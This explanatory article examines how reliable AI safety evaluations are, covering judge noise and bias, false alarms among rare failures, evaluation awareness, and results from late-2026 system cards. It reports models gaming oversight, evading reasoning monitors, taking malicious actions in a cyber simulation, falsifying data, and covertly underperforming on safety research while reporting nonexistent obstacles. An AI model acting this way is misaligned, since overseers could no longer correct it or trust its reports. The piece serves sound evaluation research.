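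To test whether these labels mattered, the researchers repeated the last step with a classifier trained on an existing collection of true and false claims. The generator learned to draw out nonsense and descriptions of violence. The classifier labelled 95% of this text false, but the text was not especially likely to be untrue, and much of it made no factual claim. The search had found a weakness in the classifier rather than in the target model. Labels from ChatGPT led to the same problem. ChatGPT gave the label "false" to only about a quarter of the statements that people had called false.

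With the human labels, the generator converged on statements about American politics. The classifiers labelled 74% of these statements false, compared with 30% of the original sample. The 74% figure is weak evidence, because the same classifiers had rewarded the generator. They recognised only 44% of the false statements and 19% of the "neither" ones among labelled statements kept out of their training. Several published examples are so garbled that a person might well have chosen "neither".

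### A judge that disagrees with itself

Petri's judge scores conversations against written descriptions of behaviours such as deceiving the user. When Anthropic had a judge score the same conversations twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. At 0.8, about a fifth of the variation in scores is noise. Averaging several scores for each conversation reduces this noise. If the noise is independent each time, two averages of five scores each would have a correlation of about 0.95.

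Averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every score. In the 2025 pilot study, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did, but agreed with them more closely on the other targets. As a judge, OpenAI's o4-mini gave mostly 1s and 10s and tended to underrate worrying conversations. Anthropic describes the evidence of favouritism as slight. It had tuned the judge's instructions for its own Claude Opus 4.1, which may have disadvantaged other companies' models. When comparing developers, it is still better to use judges from more than one of them, as the pilot did.

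Some judges also marked a conversation as misaligned when under the written rules it wasn't, apparently because something else in it was worth reporting. Anthropic added separate scales for such things, including one for "disappointing" behaviour, and the misalignment scores seemed to improve.

### What people found in 312 flags

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) had people check every failure that an automated test reported. The test compared the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with statements about safe behaviour in their system cards. Both models refused more than 95% of 97 harmful requests from a public test set. A program then produced 1,836 reworded versions of the requests, for instance by swapping words or paraphrasing. Three judge models voted on whether each reply was a refusal.

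The judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but apparently complied with a reworded one. Three researchers read all 312 and confirmed 19, or 6.1%.

| What the researchers decided | Cases |
|---|---|
| The rewording had removed the harmful intent | 159 |
| The model hadn't really complied | 94 |
| Unclear, or no agreement | 40 |
| Real failure | 19 |

The rewording program was much more accurate overall than in the flagged cases. In a sample of 150 of its requests, 89% kept the harmful intent, compared with 28% of the flagged ones. A model that refuses harmful requests will mostly answer those that have accidentally become harmless, so a large share of the flagged cases are the program's mistakes. That share grows as the target model refuses harmful requests more reliably. Wrongly drawn pictures cause the same problem in tests of image classifiers.

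Moshood and colleagues sent each flagged request four more times, and the judges counted about 80% of the new replies as compliance. This didn't expose the false alarms, because a harmless request will usually get an answer however often it is sent. A repeatable result therefore isn't necessarily a real failure.

The 19 confirmed cases still contradicted six of the nine system-card statements that this test could check. There may be more such cases, since nobody read the replies that the judges had passed. The human verdicts weren't clear-cut either, as agreement among the researchers was 0.56 out of 1 after allowing for chance.

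### When failures are rare

If failures are rare enough, even a good judge will raise more false alarms than real ones. Take an invented audit of 10,000 transcripts, of which 5 contain a real failure. The judge catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,995, or about 100. A person then receives about 104 flags, and the share that are real is

$$\frac{4}{4+0.01\times 9{,}995}\approx 0.04$$

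A judge that caught all five failures would hardly improve this, since 5 of about 105 flags would be real. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help far more, because the person would get about 14 flags, 4 of them real.

If a second judge with the same error rates checked the 104 flags, and its errors were independent of the first judge's, about one false alarm and three real failures would remain. But two language models may well make the same mistakes, and Moshood and colleagues got their 312 flags from a vote of three.

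The missed failure is now among 9,896 transcripts that nobody has a reason to read. A random sample of 100 would include it about 1% of the time. An overseer could estimate how much the judge misses by adding transcripts with known failures and counting how many of them the judge flags.

### Quoting the evidence first

Checking 104 flags can take weeks, because Petri's transcripts often run to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and a person might need an hour for each. Petri's judge has to quote its evidence before it gives a verdict. Anthropic reports that this greatly reduces invented details, but gives no figures.

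The quotes also make the judge's verdict easier to check. Petri's viewer highlights them in the transcript, so the reader can go straight to the passage and see whether it supports the verdict. If each check takes two minutes instead of an hour, checking 104 flags takes about three and a half hours.

A genuine quote can still mislead if it is read out of context. For example, a line in which the target offers to delete a log looks damning if the reader doesn't know that the user had asked for this two messages earlier. The reader therefore needs to check the surrounding messages, at least for flags that would affect a decision.

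### How a target can recognise a test

A correct verdict on a transcript may still be a poor guide to the target's behaviour in real use if the target recognised the test. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, may change how the target behaves.

The auditor's writing style can give a test away. Anthropic compared messages from Petri's auditor with human messages from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Although the auditor had instructions to write as people do, in lower case with uneven spelling and punctuation, it used "curious" 233 times as often as people did, "genuine" 183 times and "philosophical" 112 times. It also asked 5.8 times as many questions per message, and its sentences varied less. Some of the difference probably comes from unusual subject matter, which can also give a test away. For example, one of Petri's seed instructions calls for a Socratic dialogue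 about the foundations of ethics, which few customers want.

Factual slips can be even clearer signs of a test. In one scenario the messages were dated 2024, although many of the targets were trained on later text. Early versions of the auditor also gave targets vaguely named tools without explaining how they might work.

Anthropic distinguishes these avoidable slips from cues that are necessary for the test. For example, the auditor cannot find out whether a target abuses its authority without giving it unusual authority, which is itself a cue.

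### More realistic tests

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried two ways to reduce the avoidable cues. First, another model checked each of the auditor's actions before the target saw the result, and had the action rewritten if it seemed implausible. Second, researchers revised the seed instructions by adding specific names and places, removing remarks that implied nobody was watching, and making opportunities to misbehave less obvious.

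On Claude models, the realism check alone reduced stated awareness by a median of 37.2%, the revised instructions alone by 21.7%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative drops, so a model that had voiced suspicion in 20% of conversations would still voice it in about 10.5% with both.

Overall rates of misaligned behaviour stayed about the same for most targets. This is mildly reassuring, because misbehaviour should have risen if the targets had been behaving well only when they suspected a test. But about half of the stated suspicion remained, and Anthropic had no firm evidence of how much unstated suspicion had fallen.

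The drop in drastic actions that nobody had asked for is harder to interpret, since some targets probably missed the opportunity. The rate of such actions depends on two things:

$$P(\text{acts})=P(\text{notices})\times P(\text{acts}\mid\text{notices})$$

Suppose a target notices an opportunity to misbehave in 80% of conversations and takes it in 10% of those, for an overall rate of 8%. In a more realistic version of the test, it notices an opportunity in only 40% of conversations but takes it in 15% of those. The overall rate falls to 6%, although the target is now more likely to misbehave when it notices an opportunity.

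Testers can avoid this confusion by recording whether the target found the opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports this for a test with a simulated message board that contains instructions to do so. GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol both found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none, so Astra's better result didn't come from overlooking the board.

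*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), from OpenAI, describes a test that replaces invented scenarios with real conversations from earlier models and has the new model write the next reply. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's older tests as tests 99.72% of the time and the simulated conversations 5.12% of the time. It mistook real use for a test at almost the same rate, 5.38%. But because the conversations are records of past use, they don't cover situations that users haven't yet been in.

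### Suspicion that a model doesn't state

These awareness rates are based only on what a model writes in its replies or reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, showed such awareness about 13% of the time, by saying so or by refusing to answer.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal representations and found patterns associated with ideas such as "fake or suspicious content". These patterns had grown stronger during training and became active in a scenario designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When researchers suppressed them, the model voiced much less suspicion and in some cases misbehaved more. Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of being tested probably explains only part of its improvement.

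The experiment suggests that unstated awareness of being tested affects behaviour, but the result may have another explanation. A model also needs to recognise suspicious content in ordinary use, for instance to avoid helping with a fraud. Suppressing that ability might increase misbehaviour whether or not the model took the scenario for a test.

A model's stated awareness of being tested becomes a less reliable measure as models write down less of their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it can do more tasks without written reasoning. If a future model mentioned suspicions of a test less often, testers couldn't easily tell whether the tests had become more realistic or the model had stopped writing its suspicions down. According to Transformer, Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that being able to monitor written reasoning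 has "no good substitute now".

OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" to mean acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. A model that notes that a grader will check a file, then does the work as asked, is metagaming but not oversight gaming. OpenAI found that metagaming increased during training and warns that models may stop putting it into words. It detects both by having another language model read the target's reasoning, so these figures also depend on a fallible judge, which can't establish whether the reasoning caused the behaviour.

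### Awareness in the system cards of late 2026

For the September system card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a drop of 53%.

Astra might have done better because it recognised more of the tasks as tests. OpenAI checked this by leaving out every task in which either model had voiced suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than the other model. The difference therefore isn't explained by awareness the models voiced, though it could still be due to awareness they didn't voice. Flags are also rare enough that the monitor's errors matter. A false-alarm rate of 0.03% would produce about 16 of the flags for each model.

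Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra stated it was aware of being tested in 41.1% of runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At its highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of runs. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given how often Astra stated this awareness and that testing lasted only three days.

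Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions such as attacking outside software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before going beyond their permitted scope.

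The November card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. Mowshowitz quotes the passages on evaluation awareness without rates. He suspects that the model recognised the biology tests and underperformed. OpenAI's own results on one set of these tests fell slightly, while one outside evaluator found large improvements. Differences between the tests could also explain this gap.

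OpenAI's staff found one case of underperformance in GPT-6 Astra that monitors had missed. Mowshowitz quotes the company's account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers noticed that on safety research, Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform.

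The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on AI capabilities. It met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety tasks and 16% on the capabilities tasks. Marcus Williams, commenting on the results, said there was no evidence that Astra was doing this strategically. He suggested a simpler explanation, that it treats the safety tasks as dubious without openly refusing them.
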